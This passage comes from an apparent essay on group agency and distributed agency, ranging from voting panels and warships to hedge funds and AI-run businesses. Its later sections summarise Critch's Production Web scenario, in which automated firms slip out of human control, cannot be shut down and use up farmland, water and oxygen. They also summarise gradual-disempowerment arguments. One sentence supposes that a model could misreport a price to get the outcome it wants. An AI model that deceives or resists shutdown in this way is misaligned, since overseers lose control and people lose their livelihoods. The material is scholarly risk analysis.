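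Moen replies that the assessors know the rule and can vote strategically. Suppose the company uses the premise-based rule and B mainly wants to prevent the purchase. B can reject the price as well as the quality, despite thinking the price fair. The price then fails by two votes to one, and the company does not buy. B does not need to know how the others will vote, because rejecting the price can never make a purchase more likely. Moen infers that if B votes honestly and the company buys, B cared more about the company's verdict on the price than about the purchase.

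Whoever sets the agenda has a different kind of power. An organiser who wants to block the purchase can hold a vote only on whether to buy, and one who wants it to go through can use the premise-based rule. Voting theorists have shown that nearly every non-dictatorial voting procedure can be manipulated. Moen concludes that individuals control what the group decides, even if no single individual does, and that positing a group mind adds nothing to the explanation.

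Strategic voting can also give a company false beliefs. Suppose all three assessors think the price is fair, but B and C say it is too high because they want to block the purchase. The company then records a false belief that none of its members holds. Anyone who assumes that the company tries to get its facts right will mispredict its behaviour. In a separate paper, Moen uses strategic interaction among members to directly challenge List's first premise, that treating groups as agents helps to predict or explain what they do.

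Moen's case is strong for a small panel whose members know the rule and care about the result. It is weaker for an organisation that automates its purchasing, where one department may score prices, another may test quality, and neither may know the formula that combines their scores. Moen could say that whoever wrote the formula controls the outcome, but that person may have left years ago without ever considering the supplier or product now being chosen.

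Moen's explanation is also hard to test because any vote by B would seem to confirm that preferences explain the result. A strategic vote would be taken to reveal a preference about the purchase, and an honest vote a preference about the price. Testing the explanation would require independent evidence of what B cared about, such as B's emails before the vote.

List and Pettit compare a group's members to the neurons in a brain, and say that one cannot understand a person from neurons alone. Moen objects that people, unlike neurons, are strategic. But a program that compares each price with a fixed limit is not strategic either. If such programs replaced all three assessors, Moen could no longer explain the purchase by how the assessors chose to vote, and would have to point instead to the people who set the limits and the agenda. A more capable model pursuing a particular outcome, however,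 could misreport the price just as B does.

The fiction view is clearly right about a company in which one person decides everything, because the company's attitudes are then that person's attitudes. A shop whose only owner sets every target comes close to this, so "the shop ordered 300 tubs" may be shorthand for a statement about the owner.

### Looking inside the organisation

Other critics agree that organisations can be agents but think List and Pettit relied too much on outward behaviour. In *Group Agency*, a group has the beliefs and goals that make the best sense of its conduct. Strohmaier imagines a university department that chooses committee members by lot, and the same five people happen to make up both the teaching committee and the public engagement committee. At a meeting of the teaching committee, they decide to hide alarm clocks that will disrupt lectures, as a prank. An onlooker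 who sees the five buying and hiding clocks cannot tell which committee is acting.

List and Pettit could reply that the committees would admit what they intended if asked, and that what a group would do is part of its behaviour. To block this reply, Strohmaier gives each committee the power to dissolve itself or the other by forming an intention. At a joint meeting, the members toss a coin to decide whether each committee will intend to end itself or the other. Either way, both committees cease to exist. The five members know what each committee intended, but the committees' behaviour does not reveal it, and the committees can no longer be asked.

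Milder versions of that contrived example occur in business. Two people may be the only directors of both a grocery company and a property company. If they agree over lunch to buy a van, an observer may need to know what they were thinking to tell which company intends to buy it.

Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, concludes that interpreters should judge what an organisation believes and wants mainly from the attitudes of the members who take part in its internal processes, rather than treat it as a black box. This is sensible advice for the two directors, but for the purchasing panel interpreters also need to know the rule. Someone who learned only that all three assessors opposed a purchase would not expect the company to buy.

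Neither Strohmaier nor Corver gives a reason to stop believing in group agents. Strohmaier favours a functionalist theory in which a group can be an agent if its internal states play the right roles. The objection also applies less to List's later view than to the 2011 book, because he now treats an organisation's predictability only as evidence that it is an agent.

Corver's advice is harder to follow when some of the members are programs. The grocer's software is easy to inspect, since it stores the reserve of 60 tubs as a number that anyone with access can read. But a large language model contains billions of numbers that even its developers can interpret only in part. And if a program has no beliefs or goals, it has no attitudes to use as evidence of the company's attitudes.

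### When software takes over the members' roles

List describes group agents as collections of individuals. It is not obvious how many of those individuals a company could replace with software and still be a group agent.

Suppose the company replaces A, B and C with programs from three different developers and keeps the premise-based rule. No human is left on the panel, but the company can still buy something that two of its three assessors advise against. The argument that it has a position of its own is therefore as strong as before, provided that the programs' answers count as judgements. Now suppose the company replaces the whole panel with one program that checks the price and the quality and places the order. That argument no longer applies, because there are no longer several opinions to reconcile. If the program is an agent, it resembles the single person who decides everything.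 If it is a tool, one has to look for the agent among the people who set its limits or put it to use.

By this argument, the number of people a company employs matters much less than whether several parties still make its decisions under a rule. A chain whose hundred planners approve whatever one forecasting model proposes may have less of a position of its own than a company run by three programs that often disagree.

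But buying is only part of what a company does. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: purposive flexibility, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice for the group, constructing that voice, and the capacity for commitment. Software could probably take over some of these more easily than others. A program that finds another supplier when the first runs out already shows some flexibility in pursuing a purpose. A program could also help construct a company's voice by checking each new decision against earlier ones. Commitment looks harder, judging by how soon Claudius went back to giving discounts at Anthropic's office shop.

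Acquiescence and authorisation depend more on people. A company needs its staff to go along with its policies, and staff who object can argue, delay or resign. When a program that only follows instructions replaces them, the company becomes easier to direct but loses people who might have refused a bad order. Someone must also authorise the program to act for the company, as Andon Labs did with Luna.

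In most companies, software is likely to take over carrying out decisions first, while people continue to authorise what the company does and design its procedures. Such a company can still be a group agent, and a mixed group if some of its programs are agents too, though that makes it harder to decide whom to blame when something goes wrong. List expects the boundary between social and electronic hardware to blur as technology becomes part of more social systems. If people eventually left everything, including authorising and designing, to a single AI system, the company might still own the shop and hold the lease, but the AI system would be the agent running the business.

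## The view that people and machines together are the unit

The grocer's order involved the shop, its supplier and the contractor that ran the robots. Someone who thinks the grocery company is the agent can treat the other two as outsiders it deals with. But the people, machines and programs may instead have placed and filled the order together, as a human-machine ensemble. The German sociologist Werner Rammert makes the main case for this view in *Where the action is* (2008). He calls it distributed agency, meaning that people and technical systems at many points each perform part of one action.

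### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife

Rammert considers who flies a planeload of tourists to Tenerife. Most people would say the pilot, who knows the destination, commands the plane and answers for the flight. But the pilot has a co-pilot, and both talk to controllers on the ground. Accident investigations have shown that these conversations can decide whether a plane escapes a collision. The airline planned the flight, choosing the route and departure time, and it needed enough paying passengers to make the trip worthwhile. Rammert therefore has four possible actors before he considers any machines: the pilot, the crew, the scattered group of people who share the work, and the airline.

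Engineers would probably draw up a different list, starting with the engines and rudders and going on to the radio and radar equipment that lets the plane find its position. An autopilot steers for most of the flight, using programs that constantly measure and correct the plane's height, speed and direction. An automatic landing system sometimes prevents the pilot from intervening.

Rammert concludes that people, machines and programs together fly the tourists. He thinks people name a single actor because they cut one action out of a much longer stream of activity and then look for its author. For instance, people credit Descartes with "I think, therefore I am", but he was reading and answering other thinkers, and it took printers and generations of teachers to make the sentence famous. Naming one author makes the history easier to teach but gives a poor account of how it happened.

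Someone who thinks the pilot flies the plane could accept every entry on both lists and still hold that view. A flight also needs fuel, but nobody thinks the fuel flies the plane. Rammert therefore needs an account of action that includes some machines without including everything a flight depends on.

### Three levels of agency

Rammert and his colleague Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer developed such an account. They grade behaviour by its characteristics, regardless of whether a person or a machine produces it.

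| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The behaviour has an effect | A bank clerk and a cash machine hand over the same notes |
| Contingency | The actor could do something else, and selects among options | An autopilot changes course when the wind changes |
| Intentionality | Talk of beliefs and intentions guides the behaviour or makes sense of it | A pilot diverts because she believes a passenger is seriously ill |

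Each level also has degrees. Contingency, for example, ranges from picking one of several preset options to generating new actions. For the highest level, Rammert does not require the machine to have a conscious mind. He says a chess program cannot literally intend to win, but programmers can build it as if it did. Some programs do coordinate their work by exchanging messages about goals and plans.

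People do not always act at the highest level. A clerk who counts out five €100 notes may be thinking about lunch. Rammert suggests that only 5 per cent of what people do involves an intention they have reflected on, though the figure looks more like a guess than a count. A planner who confirms 300 tubs by reflex is therefore acting at a lower level than one who first thinks about the school holidays.

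Machines can move up the scale too. A simple train brake only transmits force. Engineers can add a motor, then a sensor that adjusts the pressure, then a program that starts braking by itself, and finally communication between the brakes on different wheels. Rammert thinks that mechanical language is enough for the simpler versions, and that talk of agency becomes useful only when the parts can vary their behaviour, respond to one another or look for new information. By this standard, the fuel is not an actor. The grocer's program probably isn't one either, or ranks very low, because it responds to sales by a fixed formula.

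Rammert borrows another idea from pragmatism, a philosophical tradition that looks for meaning in practice. The idea is that we often cannot tell what someone has done until we see what happens next. Suppose a man winks at a woman. If she winks back and he laughs, they are flirting. If she looks away in embarrassment and he looks away too, he may just have a nervous twitch.

Similarly, the program's next proposal restores the tubs that the planner cut from the yoghurt order, so the cut looks like a person overruling a program only when viewed alone. Neither the planner's action nor the program's explains the total delivered by itself, which is a reason to study the two together but not yet a reason to call the pair an agent.

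### Between Latour and a humans-only account

Rammert's position is a compromise between two older ones. The French sociologists Bruno Latour and Michel Callon developed actor-network theory, in which an actor need not be human. In Latour's version, anything that makes a difference to what happens can count as an actor. He wrote a paper on the sociology of a door-closer, the device that shuts a door when people leave it open. Latour thought sociologists could not explain how societies hold together because they had left such objects out.

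Rammert agrees that objects belong in the explanation but finds Latour's concept of agency too flat, because it gives no way to describe how differently a door-closer and a pilot act. Rammert also thinks Latour's method involves too little observation of what people and machines do, and too little attention to how people make sense of it.

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens distinguishes three features of an action: it changes something, the actor could have done otherwise, and the actor can explain it if asked. Rammert treats these features as levels of agency. A program that picks among suppliers but cannot explain its choice would have some agency on Rammert's scale, but none on an account that required all three features.

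Engen, Pickering and Walland (2016) also take a middle position in *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks; Impacts and Trust Implications*. They argue that machines have agency because they can pursue objectives and influence other participants, but that machines don't form their own intentions or motives. They think much of a machine's agency reflects what its designers wanted it to do.

The drawback of this compromise is that "agency" now covers things that other writers would not call agents. A door-closer reaches Rammert's level of causality because it has an effect, but it has no beliefs or goals, so it fails List's test completely. Someone who says that agency is distributed across a whole aircraft may therefore mean only that many of its parts have effects.

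### When the idea applies

Rammert does not claim that every person with a hammer forms an ensemble. He recommends the idea of distributed agency for arrangements with three features:

- human actions, machine operations and programs are so closely interwoven that separating them explains little;
- people could not perform the action without the help of a great many other contributors;
- people have delegated tasks to programs that have to choose among options in changing conditions and that interact with one another.

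A grocer with a notebook and a telephone has none of these. The automated yoghurt order has the first and perhaps the second, but its fixed formula leaves the program little to choose. The Stockholm café run by the AI system Mona fits better, because Mona found the suppliers and decided what to buy. The baristas received the goods and complained about the eggs.

How the parts of an ensemble fit together also matters. In what Rammert calls hierarchical integration, each part has a specialised task, the steps follow a fixed order and general rules govern them all. This works well for mass production, where the inputs and surroundings seldom change. In framed interactivity, activities run in parallel and are more loosely connected, and the parts adapt to the situation within limits somebody has set. In 2008 Rammert found the second arrangement mostly in research laboratories, media studios and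 video games.

The yoghurt order is hierarchical because its steps follow a fixed sequence. To make it interactive, the owner could set only a monthly spending cap and a minimum stock level. A buying program, the supplier's program and the warehouse's program would then jointly set quantities and delivery times, and revise them if a lorry broke down.

The difference affects how much the ensemble view adds. Rammert says that people can keep treating even a complex hierarchical ensemble as a reliable instrument. In the interactive version, the owner chose the limits but nobody chose the 300, and explaining it would require studying how the programs affected one another.

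### Navigation on a warship

Rammert built his idea on earlier work about thinking. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes how the navigation team on a US Navy ship works out where the ship is. Hutchins had planned to study how individuals think outside the laboratory, and he realised only after his first study period at sea how much of the thinking was spread across the team.

Near land, the team finds the ship's position by taking the direction of several landmarks. One person looks for a landmark, another measures its direction, a third draws the direction as a line on a chart, and others record and check the numbers. The ship is where the lines cross. Hutchins treats this as a single computation in which information passes from one medium to another. A direction seen through a sighting instrument becomes a spoken number, then a written one, then a pencil line. He treats the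 whole team and its instruments, rather than any one person, as the thinking system, and analyses it as a kind of computer.

Hutchins treats people and their tools as one unit because the larger system has abilities that its parts lack. A person using a chart, for example, can find a position by drawing lines instead of doing trigonometry. Hutchins does not claim that groups are always cleverer than individuals. When he simulated groups of communicating networks on a computer, more communication did not always help. What a team can do depends on how it is organised, so testing each member separately is not enough to predict it.

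The best evidence for the ensemble view comes from an equipment failure on a ship entering the narrow harbour at San Diego, which forced the team to find a new way to work out the ship's position. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that much of the team's new division of labour emerged as each person adjusted to what looked like a problem with his own task, rather than from a plan the team thought up and then adopted. Hutchins argues that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

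If Hutchins is right, a group of people and instruments can solve a problem in a way that none of the people planned. But the case is about calculation, so it supports a weaker conclusion about control. The team calculated where the ship was, while the officer in charge of its movements decided where it should go. Rammert cites the episode as an example of work that organised itself without a hierarchy. That may be true of the arithmetic, but the ship had ranks, which Hutchins explains at the start of his book because they affected who talked to whom. The thinking in a process can therefore be spread across many people and tools while one person keeps the power to stop it.

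### Five people and a hedge fund

*Assembling an Economic Actor* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2006) applies this approach to finance. The study, published in *The Sociological Review* in 2007, examines a London hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy or professional clients. The fund managed between $25 million and $100 million and employed five people. Iain Hardie and Donald MacKenzie watched it trade for four days in January 2005, interviewed the partners and collected enough of the trader's emails to fill eight lever-arch files.

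They wanted to test Callon's idea that an economic actor consists of people together with their tools, devices and algorithms. Callon calls such an arrangement an *agencement*, a French word that suggests both agency and fitting parts together.

The fund mainly traded the government bonds of countries such as Brazil, Turkey and the Philippines. In a typical deal, the trader telephoned a bank for a price, agreed to it and wrote the details on a sheet of paper. Several other people then handled the deal, although it looked like the work of one man.

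1. One of the partners entered it in a computer system that the fund leased.
2. The system sent the record to a separate company, whose Dublin office checked that the fund and the other party had recorded the same trade.
3. A large investment bank, called the fund's prime broker, transferred the money and the bonds. It had promised to do so even if the fund could not pay, which made others willing to trade with so small a business.
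4. If the fund had sold bonds it did not own, hoping to buy them back more cheaply, the bank tried to find some for it to borrow.

The knowledge behind the deals was also spread out. On the second day the trader asked his assistant for a program to convert the prices of Turkish government bonds into yields, or rates of return. The assistant used the standard definition, which counts everything the bond will pay until it matures. The trader saw at once that the results were wrong, because traders in that market divided the yearly interest payment by the price.

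The two definitions can give very different answers. An invented bond that costs 80, pays 8 a year for two years and then repays 100 has a yield of 8 ÷ 80, or 10 per cent, on the Turkish definition. On the standard definition, its yield is the rate *y* that solves 80 = 8/(1 + *y*) + 108/(1 + *y*)², which is about 21 per cent. The trader knew the local convention but in practice had to leave the programming to someone else, and the assistant, who could program, did not know the convention. Once they had corrected the calculator, anyone in the room could use it without knowing the convention or how to program.

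Other people also guided the trader's attention. Dozens of contacts emailed him comments on prices and news that he could have found on his own screens but had no time to look for. On 5 January, after a flurry of messages about Philippine bonds, he decided their price was about to fall and sold $5 million worth that the fund did not own. His colleagues also encouraged him to forget his losses and move on. Experiments suggest that individuals tend to gamble to win back what they have lost, so Hardie and MacKenzie think the fund may have behaved more rationally than a trader would alone, though four days in one office could not establish this.

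These observations explain why Hardie and MacKenzie treat the fund's people and equipment as one economic actor. The trader could not have made his trades without the partner, the systems and the bank, and the group's abilities differed from his. The law also treats the fund as the party to each deal, whoever speaks for it. But Hardie and MacKenzie prefer to study how people attribute agency rather than say where it really lies. People may attribute it to the trader, the fund or, in a crisis, "the market".

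They also admit that tracing an *agencement* is "formally endless". The bank has its own suppliers, which have theirs, and the email from Hong Kong needed undersea cables. They recommend concentrating on connections that are not obvious and that change what the actor does. This is sensible advice for researchers, but it makes the boundary of the ensemble depend partly on what they want to explain. Someone studying how the fund picks bonds might leave out the Dublin office, even though it would be the first place to look for the cause of a missing payment.

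### Dividing economic action in 2026

Two proposals from 2026 apply similar ideas to AI. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) argues that people, AI agents, robots and automatically executed rules increasingly share economic action, and that economists need a vocabulary for this. It separates choosing an action from carrying it out, checking it and correcting it. For example, software might pick a supplier and send the payment while another program verifies the invoice. People would still set goals and moral limits, interpret unusual cases and make the final override, which Gondauri and Batiashvili call human sovereignty.

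Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* starts from economic actors whose behaviour AI significantly shapes. These can be single AI systems or ensembles of people, programs and organisations whose joint agency cannot be credited entirely to any one part. Donnat then distinguishes agency from autonomy, which people often confuse. She defines agency as the power to set goals and boundaries, and autonomy as independence in carrying out eight functions: perceiving, interpreting, planning, deciding, executing, directing other agents, remembering and learning.

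She objects to giving a system one overall score for autonomy. Suppose one purchasing program scores 0.9 for planning and 0.1 for executing, another scores the reverse, and they match on everything else. Their totals are equal, but the first designs ambitious strategies that a person has to put into effect, while the second sends orders by itself according to someone else's plan. The first program's bad ideas go ahead only if the person fails to spot them, whereas the second program can act on a person's bad idea by itself.

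What a program can do also depends on what it is allowed to access. Donnat describes six "gates" that control access to legal standing, payments, digital services, the physical world, scarce resources such as energy and computing power, and the labour market. For example, Anthropic closed the payment gate by giving its shopkeeping AI no way to pay suppliers.

Only some of this rests on measurement.

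| Part of the proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Investment in AI | Measured: companies invested $252.3 billion in 2024 |
| Use of AI by firms | Measured, but surveys cover different firms and define use differently |
| Industrial robots | Measured, both as yearly installations and as robots in operation |
| Electricity used by data centres | Estimated for 2024, projected for later years |
| Jobs created and displaced by 2030 | Projected |
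| How much economic action people have delegated to AI | Not measured |
| Quality of audit trails, failures of automatic rules, people's capacity to override | Proposed for future measurement |
| Donnat's eight functions and six gates | Proposed, with no data |

Gondauri and Batiashvili describe their figures as evidence that the preconditions for shared economic action exist, and say that the figures do not measure delegation directly. Those preconditions can exist without any delegation, because a firm can spend heavily on AI and still have an employee make every decision. A factory robot that repeats one weld all day adds to the robot count without deciding anything, so Gondauri and Batiashvili do not treat industrial robots as fully autonomous agents.

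Override may be easier to measure than their list suggests. The supermarket researchers counted how often employees overrode the system, but did not establish whether they could have done so in the other cases. To find out, a firm could occasionally insert an absurd order, such as 30,000 tubs for a small shop, and see whether anybody stopped it before the deadline.

### Whether contributing to an action is acting

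Alf Hornborg, who studies human ecology at Lund University, rejects the starting point of all this work. In *Artifacts have consequences, not agency* (Hornborg, 2017), he argues for keeping the distinctions between subjects and objects and between things that can feel and things that cannot. On his view, a jet engine that fails over the Atlantic has terrible consequences, but it has not acted in the sense that a pilot acts.

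Rammert can agree with Hornborg about the engine, since he says that treating engines and rudders as agents adds little to an explanation. Most of his case concerns programs that select among options. The two still disagree about those programs, because Hornborg requires an agent to feel and an autopilot presumably feels nothing. But a test that requires feeling would also exclude companies, so anyone who accepts group agents cannot use it to exclude an ensemble of people and machines.

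A second reply is that people and machines together could act as a unit even if none of the machines is an agent. A person can throw a ball although no bone in her arm is an agent. Hornborg's claim about artefacts does not by itself rule out that a flight crew and its plane act as a unit in the same way.

This reply shows only that an ensemble could be an agent. A thrower has a single aim that guides her whole arm, but it is not clear that the Tenerife flight has one. The controllers want to keep the planes in their area apart, the airline wants to make money, and the pilots want to land safely and go home. They cooperate, but so do villagers mending a road, whom List does not regard as a group agent. So saying that the ensemble flew the tourists may just be a short way of listing the contributors.

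The hedge fund has a better claim to be a single agent, because it has one pool of money and its partners correct one another in pursuit of a common profit. But the fund is also a company, so the view that the organisation is the agent explains those facts equally well. The two views differ over the Dublin office and the prime broker, which are indispensable to the fund's trades but have their own businesses. I think they are better described as services the fund depends on than as parts of the agent, because they would serve a rival fund just as readily.

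### Power inside an ensemble

Hornborg also objects on political grounds, arguing that researchers can expose exploitative relations of power only if they keep people and things distinct. In *Subjects versus Objects* (2019), he explicitly applies this criticism to the idea of distributed agency.

Suppose warehouse workers complain that they have to pick items too fast, and the manager replies that the workers, scanners, scheduling software and customers all produce the pace together. The reply could be true, but it would still conceal the fact that the manager, unlike the workers, can lower the target immediately.

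Supporters of distributed agency can answer that the many contributors to an action need not share it equally. Rammert describes the airline as a powerful principal and the crew, by comparison, as merely executing the plan. Donnat lists the concentration of power among the risks she wants to control, and she separates setting goals from carrying them out partly to show who does which.

Tracing an ensemble can also reveal people whom the usual account leaves out. Hardie and MacKenzie found that one company providing the kind of administrative services hedge funds use had 1,300 employees, 680 of them in Mumbai. Many of them worked through the London and New York nights to find and resolve mismatched records. Traders, a small and mostly male minority of the industry's workers, earn bonuses meant to reflect their individual contributions. Because so many others contribute, deciding who deserves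 the credit is difficult and, Hardie and MacKenzie report, causes bitter conflict. In this case, attributing the work to one person hides the inequality more than attributing it to many.

These replies show that the view need not hide who has power, but Rammert's levels do not measure power. They rank how flexibly something behaves, so an autopilot that adjusts to a storm ranks above an airline employee who cancels the route with a routine keystroke, even though the employee has far more control over whether the tourists reach Tenerife.

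The powers to set goals, choose actions and stop a process are a better guide to who is in charge. At the hedge fund, the trader chose the bonds and his partners could talk him out of a trade. The prime broker did not choose the bonds, but it could monitor the fund's risks, and it could have made most of the fund's trades very hard to carry out by declining to stand behind them.

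## The view that competition drives the process and no agent controls it

If the grocer's shop closes and a different company opens one in the same building, with its own planner and forecasting program, software will probably soon be ordering yoghurt there every night too. On this view, competition between shops keeps the process going, and nobody needs to be in charge of it.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, sets out this view in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to play out no matter which agents carry out its steps.

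### A walk to a restaurant

Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. Whoever is in front does most of the navigating and those at the back mostly follow, but people change places along the way. The walk is agent-agnostic because the group reaches the restaurant whoever is leading.

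It may be easier to persuade the whole group not to go to the restaurant than to persuade one walker to leave the group. Critch thinks the same may be true of some economic processes. Shutting down one company or correcting one AI system would not stop them, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies work.

The walkers, though, keep moving because they all want dinner, whereas rival grocers share no such aim and might all prefer to compete less. To explain what keeps competition on course, Critch suggests a control loop, an arrangement that corrects departures from a path as a thermostat corrects the temperature. Despite its name, such a loop can operate when nobody controls the process. Companies that produce faster grow and slower ones shrink, so production keeps speeding up although nobody has chosen a speed.

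### The Production Web

Critch illustrates the idea with the Production Web, a fictional story he tells in several versions. The first version is as follows.

1. Technology companies sell "management assistants", programs that study a company's cash flow, work and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff directly.
2. Companies in nearly every industry adopt the software, and some use it to replace their chief executives. Those that hold back fall behind.
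3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One of these companies develops a program that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have taken over the work at most of the companies, and the staff have left with generous retirement packages.
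5. The companies sell people a wealth of very cheap goods. They find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts offer little help, because competition law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well.
6. People finally realise that the companies are pursuing objectives that conflict with human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut down the well-defended sites. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines can do without, gradually run out.

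Each company's objective is roughly to maximise production in its industry. More precisely, it is whatever objective the makers of the company's software happened to instil when they tuned it for productive business practices, and nobody can determine that objective by inspecting the software.

The other versions change who does what, and when.

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Engineering first | Software replaces engineers before managers, and a company then uses it to build the management software |
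| Banks adapt | Some banks automate and keep the companies' business. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries give way or lose importance |
| Fast version | Organisations that consist of software make deals with almost every major company within 150 days, and are covering the Earth with factories by the start of the second year |

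In every version, companies compete to produce more, people have less and less say, and governments fall behind. The ending is the same whether a bank automates itself or loses its customers to an automated rival, as long as somebody moves money at the speed of the machines. People also do very well for a while. In the fast version, the software organisations build 100,000 free houses a day by the end of the first year, and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation.

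These variations explain what Critch means by "agent-agnostic", but they are not evidence that real economies behave this way, because one author wrote them all and chose their endings. To test the idea, researchers would need to compare something like a set of industries that had automated their jobs in different orders and see whether people lost a similar amount of control in each.

A reviewer who asks every AI alignment researcher they mentor to study the post doubts Critch's further assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a company that automates too much.

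### Changing the agents or changing the competition

Critch chooses not to call competition, or any other robust process, an agent because he thinks doing so would cause more confusion than it is worth. His argument does not depend on whether a market could pass a test for agency.

Critch does not think his account replaces explanations in terms of agents. If the Production Web came about, one could say that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part but none being the main cause. One could also say that pressure to produce gradually excluded people from controlling the world. Critch compares these descriptions to chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body without contradicting each other.

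The two descriptions suggest different remedies. Focusing on the agents suggests giving every company and AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside. If the process is the problem, the remedy is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce ways of doing business that reward cooperation. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary, though he admits that it is not yet clear what level would be tolerable.

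Suppose a grocer worries that nobody looks carefully at the orders, and makes her planner work out each one by hand before seeing the software's figure. She pays for hours of work that her rivals save, and may give up within a year. If a law required the same of every grocer, none of them would lose customers by complying. She can change the ordering in her own shop with or without such a law, but she cannot make the change last across the trade on her own.

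The example also limits the claim that nobody is in control, because the legislature can make the change last. Competition is uncontrolled only where no authority has power over all the competitors, or where the authorities compete with each other, as the governments do in the version with automated banks.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to the concept, emphasises roles more than particular agents. To explain a failure, he would look first at whether the market has monopolies or unions and how regulation works in it, and then at what any one firm did. Not every process of this kind is harmful. Critch supports a proposal to have suppliers of regulation compete, which he thinks could protect people from the risks of AI whichever supplier did the work.

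### The ascended economy

The companies in the Production Web stop serving people even though people founded them, own them and buy from them. The blogger Scott Alexander had tried to work out how that could happen in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay he labelled obviously speculative.

Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software, and each change raises its profits. Next, an investment fund run by an algorithm buys the company, and its only remaining customers are operators of lorries that carry raw materials. If the same thing happened everywhere,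 the economy could keep growing with hardly any connection to what people want. Alexander calls this an ascended economy.

He also describes the smallest economy that could run without people. One company turns steel into mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts payment in the other's product, so they could keep trading and expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

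Alexander then argues against his own idea. The first companies must sell to people, the next can sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately serve human demand. Similarly, tracing ownership back through enough funds and companies should always lead to human shareholders. Nobody would have a reason to pay for a loop of steel and robots, so he concludes that it would have to arise by accident.

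A chain of companies could gradually lose its purpose by accident if each served the next slightly imperfectly. If every company passed on 99 per cent of what its customer wanted, and the errors only added up, a hundred companies would pass on 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In practice some errors would cancel out, and dissatisfied customers would correct others. Alexander mentions a real accident on a small scale, in which two pricing algorithms reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million. This shows that programs can produce a result nobody wanted, but not that they could form an economy that sustains itself.

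Alexander did not expect an ascended economy either. He thought a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around such companies.

### Growing richer while losing influence

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) does not depend on a closed loop or an accident. The paper first asks why the economy serves people as well as it does. One reason is that people deliberately influence it, for instance through boycotts and strikes. Kulveit and colleagues think the more important reason is that companies need people's labour, and people spend their wages on what they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour.

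Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do more complicated work. If AI can do nearly all of that work too, wages will no longer be the main way that money reaches people. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why companies would go along with this:

- a company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that does not;
- anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system, whereas a human expert takes years to train;
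- employers face minimum wages, payroll costs and safety rules that mostly do not apply to software;
- people and companies invest less in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

No AI system has to seek power for any of this to happen, and no company has to want people to lose influence.

People could become richer even as their share of spending fell. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and expect people in such an economy to live on investments, government payments or a basic income. Suppose people account for 70 of the 100 units spent in an economy. Total spending then grows twentyfold to 2,000 units, while people's spending grows fourfold to 280. If prices stay the same, people can buy four times as much, but their share of spending has fallen from 70 per cent to 14 per cent. A builder deciding between flats and a data centre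 would receive far more bids for the data centre, and most new production might go towards running AI systems.

Prices might rise, because flats and data centres both need land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "absolute disempowerment" for a scenario in which AI systems outbid people for such resources, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks wealthy. Entertainment could still be plentiful and cheap.

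Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would move the problem from the economy to the state. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has to keep them productive and cooperative. If citizens depend on payments from the government instead, it has less reason to listen to them and more power over them. States funded by oil revenue already show some of this pattern.

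The steps in these accounts have very different kinds of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Companies let software make routine decisions | Evidence, including the supermarket chain whose employees left most of the software's orders unchanged |
| Companies that keep people in charge lose to those that do not | Argument. The AI-run shop in San Francisco and café in Stockholm had not made a profit |
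| People's share of income falls | Argument. The US labour share has been stable so far |
| Governments listen less to people whose taxes they do not need | Argument, with oil states as a historical comparison |
| Automated companies trade mainly with one another | Scenario |
| Nobody can shut the companies down | Scenario |
| Land, water and oxygen run out | Scenario |

Competition may also not replace people outright at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems that work alone. Some of the winners in that first period would still be people.

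### Where a firm that served its shareholders would go wrong

In the comments on Critch's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked why any company in the Production Web would aim to maximise production if its software were aligned with its shareholders, meaning that it did what they wanted. He argued that such a company would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then use the proceeds for its shareholders, who presumably want food and oxygen. He asked Critch to identify the decisions in which the company turned against them. He also asked why an AI chief executive would not warn the board about what was coming, and why companies that could secure electricity for their factories could not secure drinking water for their owners. Vanessa Kosoy similarly objected that the programs in the story were not aligned with their users.

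Critch replied by describing a sequence of decisions in which the AI chief executive follows instructions throughout. At first, the AI meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. The board then finds that the meetings slow the company down, and tells the AI to act without them more often. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop delegating in this way, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law may hinder.

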